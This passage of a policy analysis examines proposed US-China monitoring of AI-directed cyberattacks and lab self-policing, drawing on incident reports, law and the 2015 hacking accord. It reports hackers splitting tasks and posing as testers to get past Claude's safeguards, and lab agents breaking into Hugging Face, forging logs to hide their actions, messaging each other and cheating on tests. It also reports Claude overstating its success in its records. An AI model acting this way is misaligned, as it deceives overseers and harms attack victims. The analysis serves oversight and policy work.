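Nikkei Asia's report of Sunday 6 September covered the leaders' meeting, not the talks beforehand. It cited anonymous people familiar with the preparations. According to TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*, the Americans intended to bring up AI safety when Xi visited the White House on 24 September, and their first concern was curbing AI-directed cyberattacks. Beijing wanted to use the meeting to reopen discussion of export controls on advanced chips. In TNW's account, Nikkei's sources did not describe either demand as a condition for meeting the other.

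Nikkei's report supports part of the Reuters story, since two news organisations, each with its own anonymous sources, had now reported that Washington wanted to talk to Beijing about attacks by AI systems. It gives much weaker support to the monitoring proposal. The plan Nikkei described, which would follow the activity of AI agents in real time, was Mundie's, and TNW notes that he was promoting it on his own account and not for the administration. Chen, however, reported that Mundie was testing Chinese reactions to *American* proposals. Mundie may have been doing both, or Chen's source may have heard his idea and mistaken it for the government's. TNW attributes the self-policing proposal only to Reuters, so the evidence for it still came from one person.

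TNW is a secondhand source for Nikkei's reporting and makes at least one error of its own. It says the two countries announced the talks in July, but Reuters reported them citing anonymous sources, and neither government confirmed the plan.

Nikkei also reported that, at a recent meeting, American delegates had warned senior Chinese officials not to rely on the Great Firewall, which filters internet traffic across China's border, to protect them from AI risks. One person familiar with the talks told Nikkei that the Chinese leadership seemed "overly confident" about it. The firewall would not stop agents that were already running on computers inside China, or agents that attacked through a connection it allows. But it can block a connection whether a person or a program makes it, so TNW overstates the point when it comments that such a system does nothing to a swarm of agents. If Nikkei's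 account is right, at least some Americans thought they still had to persuade Beijing of the danger before they could interest it in a remedy.

### What the reports left open

Neither Reuters nor, in TNW's account, Nikkei identified who would do the monitoring. It could have been intelligence services, civilian cybersecurity agencies, the labs themselves or a new joint body. These would have different information, since a lab can watch what customers do with the models it hosts, while a government agency is more likely to learn of an attack from the victim. The reports do not specify whether the two governments would watch for attacks on each other, attacks on anyone, or only attacks by agents that had escaped their developers' control. Nor do they mention the difficulty that some AI-directed attacks might come from the governments' own intelligence services.

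Chen's source gave no example of what the labs would share. It could have been anything from the internet address an attack came from to the full record of an agent's actions. A lab would lose almost nothing by sharing the address, but the full record might show a competitor how the model works or show an attacker how to get past its safeguards.

It is also unclear from Chen's sentence who would receive the information. OpenAI, for example, might send it directly to a Chinese company such as Zhipu. Or each lab might report to its own government, which would give officials in Washington and Beijing control over everything that was passed on. Chen did not name the labs that Washington had in mind or report that anyone had consulted them.

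The reports also mention no inspections, no penalties for a lab that failed to do its part, and no procedure for deciding whether a lab had concealed something. The proposal was to "ask" the labs, so they may have been under no obligation. Reuters's sources had said that OpenAI officials knew about the German wiki for weeks before the company confirmed the incident. As Chen described it, the proposal would not have penalised such a delay or given the other government a way to discover it.

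## What joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks would require

Neither government has published a design for joint monitoring, so how it might work has to be inferred from proposals by outside researchers, Anthropic's account of how it caught hackers using its model in 2025, and the 2015 agreement on hacking between Presidents Barack Obama and Xi. In outline, someone would have to notice an attack, work out that an AI system is directing it, and judge it serious enough to report. One government would then have to give the other information it can use.

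### Who can see an attack

Up to four parties may see part of an AI-directed attack: the provider that runs the model for its customers, the cloud host that rents out the computers running the attacker's other programs, the victim, and the victim's government.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The user's instructions, the model's replies and the account they belong to | Attacks that use any other company's model |
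| Cloud host | Which customer rents the machines, and how much traffic they send and where | What the customer's programs are for |
| Victim | Connections, logins and missing data on its own network | Which model is behind the attack, if any |
| Government | Reports from many victims, foreign intelligence, and records it can legally demand | Most attacks, until a company comes forward |

The company providing an AI model is best placed to see when it is being used in a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. At peak times the group's system made thousands of requests, several every second, far faster than a person can type. Anthropic also found a large mismatch between the data going into Claude and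 the text coming out, which it took as a sign that the model was analysing stolen information itself and not explaining things to a human reader.

The victims would have found it much harder to tell that an AI system was involved. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, that security professionals use in legitimate tests. Those tools worked faster than a person long before AI agents existed. A victim can therefore infer from an attack's speed that it is automated, but not that a model is choosing the next step.

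Even a provider can miss an attack for a while. The hackers split their operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Anthropic caught them only because they kept going for so long.

### When the model is open-weight

When an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, there is no provider who can close the attacker's account. Such models also "cannot be recalled once released", according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by China Daily. If the attacker rents computers to run the model, the cloud host may notice the heavy computing, but many honest customers do just as much. If the attacker owns the computers, only the victim and the government are left to detect the attack, and they are the two parties least able to tell that a model is involved.

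Any exchange between the two countries would be lopsided. The leading American companies run their most capable models themselves, so they would often have something to report. Chinese labs could monitor customers of their own online services, but not people who had downloaded their models. If few warnings came from China, American officials might suspect bad faith even when the Chinese labs had nothing to pass on.

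Attackers can also choose the model that exposes them least. A group that lost its Claude accounts in 2025 could have moved to Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 by the summer of 2026. As open models improve, monitoring by providers will increasingly catch only careless attackers and the labs' own runaway agents.

### From detection to warning

"Monitoring" could mean a steady exchange of information or an alarm for emergencies. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event. An alarm needs a threshold for which events to report, or the people receiving it will soon get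 too many alerts and stop paying attention.

The most developed proposal for an alarm is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. It defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The Hugging Face break-in might not have met this high bar. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* sets out a broader test that includes near misses, if they reveal a poorly controlled risk that matters to other developers or countries. The break-in would easily pass that test, but so would many lesser incidents, and each government would have to decide how many of its companies' embarrassing failures it was willing to report to a rival.

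Someone in each government also has to apply the threshold. Karson and Koh suggest, as one option, that the State Department run the American side with technical support from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, or the Cyberspace Administration could lead. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military channels are more likely to close when relations are bad. This arrangement would pair diplomats with technical staff, but it would not fully close the gap between expertise and authority that the Asia Society described.

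A company would often make the first decision. If OpenAI's staff do not recognise an incident, or do not tell the government about it, State Department officials have nothing to judge. Karson and Koh accept that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but argue for setting up the channel anyway because AI risks are growing quickly and a bilateral arrangement will take time to negotiate.

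They would limit messages to technical facts and exclude intelligence and any claim about who was responsible. A useful message about a runaway agent might contain the internet addresses the agent was using, the software flaw it exploited, whether it was still active and what its developer had done to stop it. The receiving government could then block those addresses, warn other likely victims, search for the same traces on its own networks and report what it found.

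All this would have to happen quickly. In an example from Anthropic's report, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target, find a flaw, write an exploit and start exploring the network from inside. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the attack. Karson and Koh note that the two countries' Defense Telephone Link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

### Craig Mundie and real-time monitoring

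Craig Mundie, who co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI, wanted more than an alarm system. According to TNW, he proposed monitoring AI agents in real time as part of a joint framework for preventing attacks. He was promoting the plan privately while also, Chen reported, sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals.

These roles can be compatible in unofficial diplomacy. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes how governments sometimes use Track II talks to test ideas at little risk. Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, said that after the two countries' military talks broke down in 2022, American officials used Track II meetings to suggest how they might resume, then took the ideas into formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the talks in 2023. Mundie's plan could therefore have been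 a private idea that Washington was happy to see tested. Chinese officials would have had reason to listen either way, but not to treat it as an American offer.

Neither TNW nor Chen explains how the monitoring would work. One version would let each government watch agents in the other country in real time. This is hard to imagine, because American companies would have to show Chinese officials what their customers were doing, and Chinese companies would have to do the same for American officials. In a more modest version, each country's labs would monitor their own agents continuously, and the governments would exchange only the resulting alerts. That would be faster than waiting for a victim to complain, but it would still miss agents built on downloaded models.

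Hugging Face itself detected the intruder on its systems, so TNW is only partly right that no monitoring system caught the agents there or on the German wiki. TNW argues that a bilateral framework would try to close this gap, but the more serious failure was inside OpenAI, which could have fixed it without Beijing's help. Real-time monitoring has to work inside a lab before two governments can build on it.

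People outside the labs were working on the related problem of which signs to look for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a method for spotting an AI system that is escaping control. The method, which the institute's staff presented in Shanghai and Beijing, adapts the "indications and warning" approach that intelligence agencies use to detect a coming crisis. A shared list of such signs would be a modest start that would not require either side to open its systems to the other.

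### When a lab's own agents attack

If an American lab's AI agents broke into a Chinese electricity company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company would see only a skilled intruder using computers in the United States. The Chinese government might then suspect the US government.

The danger grows if the target is military. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), a Reuters explainer from the week before the summit, describes how an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave a government minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked. Security experts from both countries had proposed a hotline for incidents with autonomous AI. A Chinese scholar quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue* warned that others could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, and called for a way to communicate about such incidents.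 A Lawfare article had already argued for AI crisis hotlines in 2024.

A warning would reduce the risk of retaliation and give Beijing the technical details it needed to remove the agents. Washington would reveal few secrets by sending it, because it would describe an American company's accident rather than an American intelligence operation.

A warning might come too late, however. If OpenAI had been as slow to notice an attack on a Chinese victim as it was with Hugging Face, Washington could not have warned Beijing for more than a week. By then the victim would probably have found the intruder, and Beijing might have spent several days drawing its own conclusions.

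The channel might therefore be more useful for questions than for warnings. Chinese officials could send the addresses and code they had found and ask whether any American lab recognised them. This would work even if the lab had noticed nothing wrong, as long as someone in Washington could get every major lab to search its records within hours. In the summer of 2026, no American agency was clearly responsible for arranging such searches.

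A hotline would also work only if both sides answered it. Karson and Koh recall that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese military plane collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left the military line unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Karson and Koh recommend using the hotline regularly in quiet periods, so that the people at each end know each other and a call does not in itself signal a crisis. That might help with staffing and habit, but not if China's leaders deliberately left calls unanswered to send a message.

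### When the suspected attacker works for the other government

The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is a much harder case. Anthropic attributed it with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The campaign had roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

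Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it had taken by intelligence value. The human operators chose the targets and, at a few points, approved the use of an exploit or stolen password or decided which data to take. Over a ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

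China denied involvement the day after the disclosure. According to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the report, but criticised "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking. This was a weak rebuttal because Lin did not address any particular claim, but he had a point about the evidence. Anthropic did not disclose how it had identified the hackers or name any of the targets. Its account of the attack is credible because it held the records of what Claude had done, but outsiders had to rely on the company's word about who gave the instructions.

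If joint monitoring had existed, American officials would have had good reason not to use it. If they had alerted Beijing during those ten days, the hackers' employer could have learned which intrusions Anthropic had found and, by implication, which it had not. The account bans would have revealed some of this, but not how far the investigation had progressed. If officials had contacted Beijing afterwards, they would in effect have been asking it to investigate its own security services.

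Karson and Koh would leave "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" to other mechanisms. That exclusion is sensible, but it works only if officials know who the attacker is before they decide whether to share. A provider that has just noticed thousands of suspicious requests may not know whether they come from a criminal gang, a spy agency or an overzealous security tester. Waiting for an attribution would delay Washington's warnings about criminals, while sharing without one would sometimes tip off a spy agency. Cautious US officials would probably withhold reports of any sophisticated attack that might have come from China, and Beijing would do the same with attacks that might have come from the United States, so the two governments would share only accidents and fairly obvious crime.

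That is still worth having, but it is a good deal less than the phrase "monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks" suggests.

### The precedent of 2015

The two countries had tried to cooperate on hacking before. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015, he and Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage. According to the White House fact sheet of 25 September 2015, they also agreed to respond promptly to requests for help with malicious cyber activity, to cooperate in investigating crimes and collecting electronic evidence, and to act against attacks coming from their territory. Ministers would review the responses twice a year, and a hotline would handle any problems in responding to requests.

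The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work* (2018) lists the loss of US government personnel records to Chinese hackers among the failures of the Obama years. A theft like that, for intelligence rather than profit, would not have broken the agreement. Much of the campaign Anthropic described might not have broken it either, depending on what the hackers wanted from the companies they attacked.

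Cooperation started slowly. The first ministerial dialogue took place in December 2015. Officials held a joint tabletop exercise in April 2016 and settled the hotline's scope and procedures in June, as The Diplomat's *China-US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016) reported. CyberScoop's *U.S. moves ahead on anti-cybercrime cooperation with Chinese* dates the hotline's launch to the third dialogue, in December 2016, more than fourteen months after the presidents had promised it. At the same meeting, the two sides agreed to begin sharing indicators, the technical traces defenders use to recognise an attack. This agreement, the closest precedent for joint monitoring, came only weeks before Obama left office.

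Freedom House (2015) cites a *Washington Post* report that Chinese officials had, for the first time, arrested hackers whom American officials had identified. Freedom House treated the arrests as a response to the threat of sanctions, which suggests that Beijing cooperated under pressure and not because a new procedure was working well.

Chinese theft of American trade secrets fell. The security firm FireEye examined 182 intrusions into US targets by 72 Chinese groups since early 2013 and found a steep but incomplete decline, according to The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the firm counted 60 intrusions in February 2013 and only a handful by 2016, but quoted a critic who thought the sample was too small to show a trend.

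It is unclear how much of the decline the agreement caused, because it had begun earlier. In NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*, FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, attributed the decline to embarrassment after his company exposed a Chinese military hacking unit in 2013, the US indictment of five of its officers in 2014, and the threat of sanctions just before the summit. Some of the hacking may also have become harder to detect or moved elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* notes that a senior US Justice Department official found the attacks fewer but more focused, and that the security company Kaspersky reported a near-tripling of Chinese hacking against Russian defence, nuclear and aviation firms in early 2016.

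The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, according to The Washington Times (2018). Mandia's explanation of the decline may also explain why the agreement faded. If indictments and the threat of sanctions were the main cause of the decline, a promise could not replace them once that pressure eased or Washington began using it for other purposes. By late 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, and Beijing had less to gain from good behaviour on hacking. The agreement's wording also weakened it, because it depended on whether a thief intended to benefit a company, which is difficult to prove from traces on a network.

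An article in Lawfare is more hopeful, arguing that private firms such as FireEye supplied the evidence that each side was keeping its word, which neither government could easily have done for the other. AI labs could do something similar, but only for the models they run themselves. FireEye could also count stolen trade secrets by investigating victims' networks, but a victim often cannot tell whether an AI system directed an attack.

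Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, point to a standing agreement under which the US and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such talks can last if they are regular and narrow and both sides find them useful. Joint monitoring of accidents would fit that description better than the 2015 agreement did, because neither government would have to give up something it wanted to do.

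### Secrets, blame and false alarms

A warning can reveal how the sender learned of an attack. The law firm Akin Gump raised this problem in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, writing of the 2015 agreement that Washington might not want to document its proof against China because doing so could compromise intelligence. Some Americans also doubted that Beijing wanted the talks for their stated purpose. One analyst told Axios that China had used the earlier AI talks mainly to gather information about the United States (*Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, 2026).

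Karson and Koh's restriction to technical facts addresses much of this concern when the incident is an accident. The address of a runaway agent reveals little about how its developer found it. Companies also already publish a good deal about incidents. Anthropic's public report of November 2025, which the hackers could read, described their request rates and disguises. In an espionage case, however, any message about the attack, however worded, reveals that the defender has noticed something, and that alone is valuable to the attacker.

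The two governments also rarely agree about who is responsible for an attack. In March 2025 the United States indicted 12 Chinese nationals, two of them officials, over attacks that included a breach of the US Treasury, which would lead the 2026 talks. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the accusations groundless and accused US intelligence of attacking two Chinese technology companies. If every warning had to name the attacker, the two governments would end up using the channel for disputes like this one.

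A joint monitoring channel could avoid some disputes over blame by excluding spying, but it could not avoid blame entirely. Trump may have made the exclusion easier. Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026) reported that after the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump said he and Xi had discussed each other's hacking. He added, "We spy like hell on them too." Defense One's *Trump says he and Xi talked US, Chinese cyberattacks, spying* (2026) noted that he seemed to suggest Xi had tacitly confirmed what lower Chinese officials routinely deny. Governments that privately accept that both of them spy can exclude spying without pretending that it does not happen. But the channel is valuable because it can reassure a victim that an attack was an accident, and "our lab lost control of this" is a claim about responsibility.

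False alarms are likely too. The hackers Anthropic caught had posed as security testers, so a provider may mistake real testers for hackers. Anthropic also found that Claude often exaggerated its success in its own records, for example by reporting stolen passwords that did not work. A provider that relied on such records without checking them would warn of break-ins that never happened, and checking each one might take days.

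Godek and Elmgren want the two sides to agree on definitions in advance and review each incident together afterwards. The Chinese scholar who warned about misread malfunctions also proposed joint or parallel exercises. Through these reviews and exercises, the officials involved would learn what a typical warning looks like and how often warnings are wrong. The harm from a mistaken warning depends mostly on how the receiver responds. Searching a network for a few suspicious addresses would do little harm, but disconnecting a bank or preparing to retaliate could do much more.

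## What self-policing by AI labs would mean in each country

Chen's source did not explain how labs would "police themselves", but a lab has only a few ways to stop its models from attacking other people's computers. Before releasing a model, it can have specialists try to make the model break into practice networks, and add safeguards or delay release if it succeeds too often. Once customers are using the model, the lab can automatically filter their requests, investigate suspicious accounts and close them. It can keep its own agents on test machines without internet access, and store logs where the agents cannot alter them. If something goes wrong anyway, it can tell the victim, the government or other labs. A lab loses control of an open-weight model once it releases it.

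Labs in both countries already do some self-policing. American labs act mostly on their own promises, backed by one state law. Chinese law requires more, but it was written mainly to address illegal content and ordinary hacking.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model before release | Mostly promises; California makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and follow it | Law, for services open to the Chinese public, though the tests mainly concern content |
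| Watching customers and closing accounts | Company policy | Law: providers must act against illegal use and report it |
| Containing a lab's own agents | Promises; in California, safety frameworks must cover internal use | Promises and official guidance |
| Reporting incidents | California law, usually within 15 days | Law, within one to four hours for serious cybersecurity incidents |
| Reporting software flaws | Voluntary | Law: the maker of the product must tell the state within 48 hours |

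### The June executive order and its secret criteria

Federal policy rests on Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get the model early, and help officials choose those partners. The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence or permit.

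Officials had 60 days to design the arrangement. On 4 August, three days after the deadline, they were still going through a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, and the White House had no plans to publish it (Fortune, 2026). The administration finalised the framework later that month and kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns*.

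The threshold is secret because publishing it could reveal what American agencies know about attacking and defending networks, as the Asia Society explains. But the secrecy also hurts developers. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, pointed out that the government only has to share its results "as appropriate" and has no deadline for replying, and that a developer can do little to challenge a decision when both the record and the standard are hidden. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

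The secrecy also made the order a poor starting point for talks with China, because Washington could hardly ask Chinese labs to test their models against a standard it would not show them. Domino Theory, a news site, lists another criticism, that the government will review only closed models and so miss China's open ones. The order's text does not exclude open models, but Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer theirs to the NSA for review.

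Another part of the order is closer to what Chen's source described. It told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would voluntarily work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The Treasury was therefore already responsible for voluntary information sharing at home when it prepared to discuss AI with Beijing. The idea of sharing between labs may have come from this, although no official has said so.

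### What American companies have promised

American AI companies have made voluntary safety commitments since 2023, when they gave the Biden administration a list covering testing, security and information sharing. The companies intended these to last only until regulation on the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), but Congress never passed that regulation. On the public evidence, the companies kept some commitments much better than others. They did especially badly on showing how they protected their models from theft, which is a serious gap because a lab cannot police a stolen model.

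At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each company would set thresholds above which it considered risks intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The Chinese lab Zhipu AI signed alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so these commitments are the closest thing to a precedent for asking labs in both countries to police themselves.

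A typical framework lists dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a complex cyberattack without help, and the safeguards a company must have in place before it releases a model with each ability. The company sets the thresholds, runs the tests and can rewrite the document. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A careless release by a Chinese lab could therefore lead OpenAI to weaken its precautions, which is a good reason for the US and China to discuss such frameworks.

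Outsiders have some access through CAISI's voluntary testing agreements. The government extended these to Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

On 29 September, four days after the summit with Xi ended, Trump and six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and to give their oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking. Independent auditors would check whether the systems worked as their designers intended, and a committee of each company's board would review reports on the controls. Nobody announced a way to enforce these commitments, according to Duball in *White House,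 major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". By then, if not earlier, the approach Washington had reportedly proposed to Beijing was official US policy. It is unclear how long that policy will last. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If the board had real powers, the labs would no longer be policing themselves.

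### California's reporting law

The main American law on the subject is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must write and publish their own safety framework. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow that framework.

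Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. As enacted, the law recognises four kinds of incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's trained parameters that results in death or injury;
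- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries, so only the deception clause could plausibly apply. The agents forged logs to hide their actions, but the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI could argue that agents trying to cheat on a test did not come close to that threshold, while a regulator could reply that agents able to seize a research cluster might have done far more harm. The case for applying the law to the German wiki is even weaker.

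The deadline would not have helped much anyway, because it runs from discovery and does not make a company look for problems. OpenAI's main failure was taking so long to discover what its agents were doing.

The federal government could override California's law. According to Domino Theory, Trump signed an order in late 2025 aimed at state laws that conflict with the federal government's "minimally burdensome" approach to AI. Congress has also tried to override state AI rules. Duball reports that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation after the September accord, so overriding California's law could leave the country with no incident-reporting rule for frontier models.

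### What Chinese law requires

China has no single AI law. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to put chatbots and similar services through a security assessment and register them with the Cyberspace Administration before opening them to the Chinese public. Domino Theory describes the assessments as content security tests. A model could pass by refusing to discuss forbidden political subjects and still be highly capable of hacking.

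Under the same rules, a provider that finds a customer using its service illegally must restrict or suspend that customer, keep the records and inform the authorities. While American companies close accounts under their terms of service, Chinese companies are legally required to act. But the rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so they would not cover an unreleased prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

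China, like the United States, relies on promises and guidance for such risks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance, promising among other things to set up safety teams and red-team their models. In September 2025, a government-backed standards committee and the national computer emergency centre, CNCERT, issued a second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers cyber misuse and loss of control and includes a system for grading risks. The Asia Society calls the framework the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks, and a natural reference for technical talks. But the society also notes that testers do not seem to work as closely with China's labs as CAISI does with American ones.

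China's deadlines for reporting incidents are far shorter than California's. Under measures in force since 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious cybersecurity incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. The duty covers the top three of four severity grades, which include leaks of more than a million people's personal data. The operator whose network suffers the incident must report it. A Chinese bank that found rogue agents on its servers would therefore have to report them at once, but it is less clear whether the lab that lost control of them would have to report anything.

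Regulations from 2021 require a company that learns of a security flaw in its own product to report it within 48 hours to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which passes the details to the police's cybersecurity centre and to CNCERT. The rule binds the product's maker but only encourages independent researchers to report, so it is narrower than many foreign accounts suggest. Another article, which matters as much for the American proposal, forbids anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker.

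In practice the state has expected more than the 2021 rules require. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a critical flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The rules allowed this, and they did not require Alibaba to tell the ministry, because Alibaba did not make Log4j. The ministry still suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry as well. A Chinese lab deciding whether to warn an American one would remember the case.

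### What American labs already share with each other

American labs exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about threats, weaknesses in safeguards and worrying new capabilities. They are competitors, and some of their executives are openly hostile to each other, which suggests that rivalry alone does not prevent this kind of exchange. However, all six are American companies under the same courts, and they do not have to worry that a foreign intelligence service will read what they send.

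Anthropic and the US government's nuclear security agency developed a classifier, a program that flags conversations likely to help someone build a nuclear weapon. According to the Asia Society, they have been sharing the method with other developers through the forum. Those developers can use it to build their own classifiers without seeing the classified information that went into the original.

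### What American and Chinese labs could safely exchange

Labs in the two countries could do something similar for cyberattacks. The safest information to share would be descriptions of failures. If OpenAI had told Zhipu that agents in separate tests were leaving each other messages, Zhipu could have searched its own logs for the same behaviour, and OpenAI would have given away almost nothing. Testing methods and the internet addresses used in past attacks are also fairly safe to share. Addresses could be especially useful when a hacker moves between services. A group that Anthropic has banned might open an account on Zhipu's online service the next day, and Zhipu would have no other way of knowing about the ban.

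Exploits, unrepaired software flaws and prompts that defeat a model's safeguards are risky to share because the recipient could use them to attack. A complete record of an agent's actions is also risky, since it may contain customers' data and step-by-step reasoning that a rival could use for distillation. After the accusation against Moonshot AI, no American lab would willingly send such records to Beijing.

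Competition law is probably the smallest legal obstacle. US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns, and a 2015 law protects private companies that share it. But Congress let the law lapse for several weeks in 2025 and then renewed it only for short periods. The law also doesn't protect foreign powers, a term that can cover a company controlled by a foreign government. A joint promise by labs to delay or withhold models would be much riskier than sharing warnings, because an agreement among competitors not to sell something looks like a cartel, whatever the motive.

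Export rules are a harder problem. The United States put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, so American companies need a licence to send it controlled technology. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's main centres for testing models, was added the same year. Published information is generally exempt, so the simplest solution is for a lab to publish its warning, but attackers can then read it too. The rules can also cover much more than hardware. In 2026, as the Asia Society recounts, the Commerce Department used them to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, because adversaries might find ways around its safeguards. A lab that privately told a Chinese company how someone had bypassed such safeguards would be taking a considerable legal risk. Washington could solve this by issuing a general licence for defined kinds of warning.

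An American licence would not change what a Chinese lab must tell its own government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. If Anthropic warned Zhipu about an unrepaired flaw in Zhipu's own software, Zhipu would have to inform the ministry within 48 hours. The 48-hour rule would not apply to a flaw in another company's product, but the Alibaba case suggests that Zhipu would be wise to report it anyway. China's ban on sending undisclosed flaws abroad would usually prevent Zhipu from sharing such information with Anthropic. American labs would therefore do best to assume that the Chinese state will see everything they send, and to leave out unrepaired flaws.

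Chinese labs have a similar worry. The Asia Society observes that close cooperation between Washington and the leading AI companies has reinforced Beijing's view that the companies are part of the American security state. A Chinese lab that reported an embarrassing incident to OpenAI could reasonably expect the information to reach the NSA.

### The case for leaving it to the labs

Self-policing is faster than legislation. Anthropic began closing the accounts of the suspected Chinese hackers in 2025 as soon as it identified them, without waiting for a court or a regulator. After the September accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advancing technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier report by a congressional task force on AI, and called consensus "elusive".

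The labs also have the expertise. Trump told reporters that it was hard for anyone to come in from outside and examine the models because "they're very complex", and knowledge of how frontier models behave is indeed concentrated in a few teams at the leading companies. But outsiders can learn. METR's investigators came to a better understanding of why the agents acted as they did than OpenAI had at first, though only because the company gave them access.

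The two governments would also not need a treaty, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Both had just signed the Carolina Principles, under which countries should apply existing rules to new technology and write new ones only for "novel considerations". Asking companies to do more voluntarily is consistent with those principles, and it avoids the question of how either country would inspect the other's labs. But a government can drop a policy as easily as it adopts one. Trump revoked Biden's order on disclosing safety tests within hours of taking office in 2025.

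### Whether labs can judge themselves

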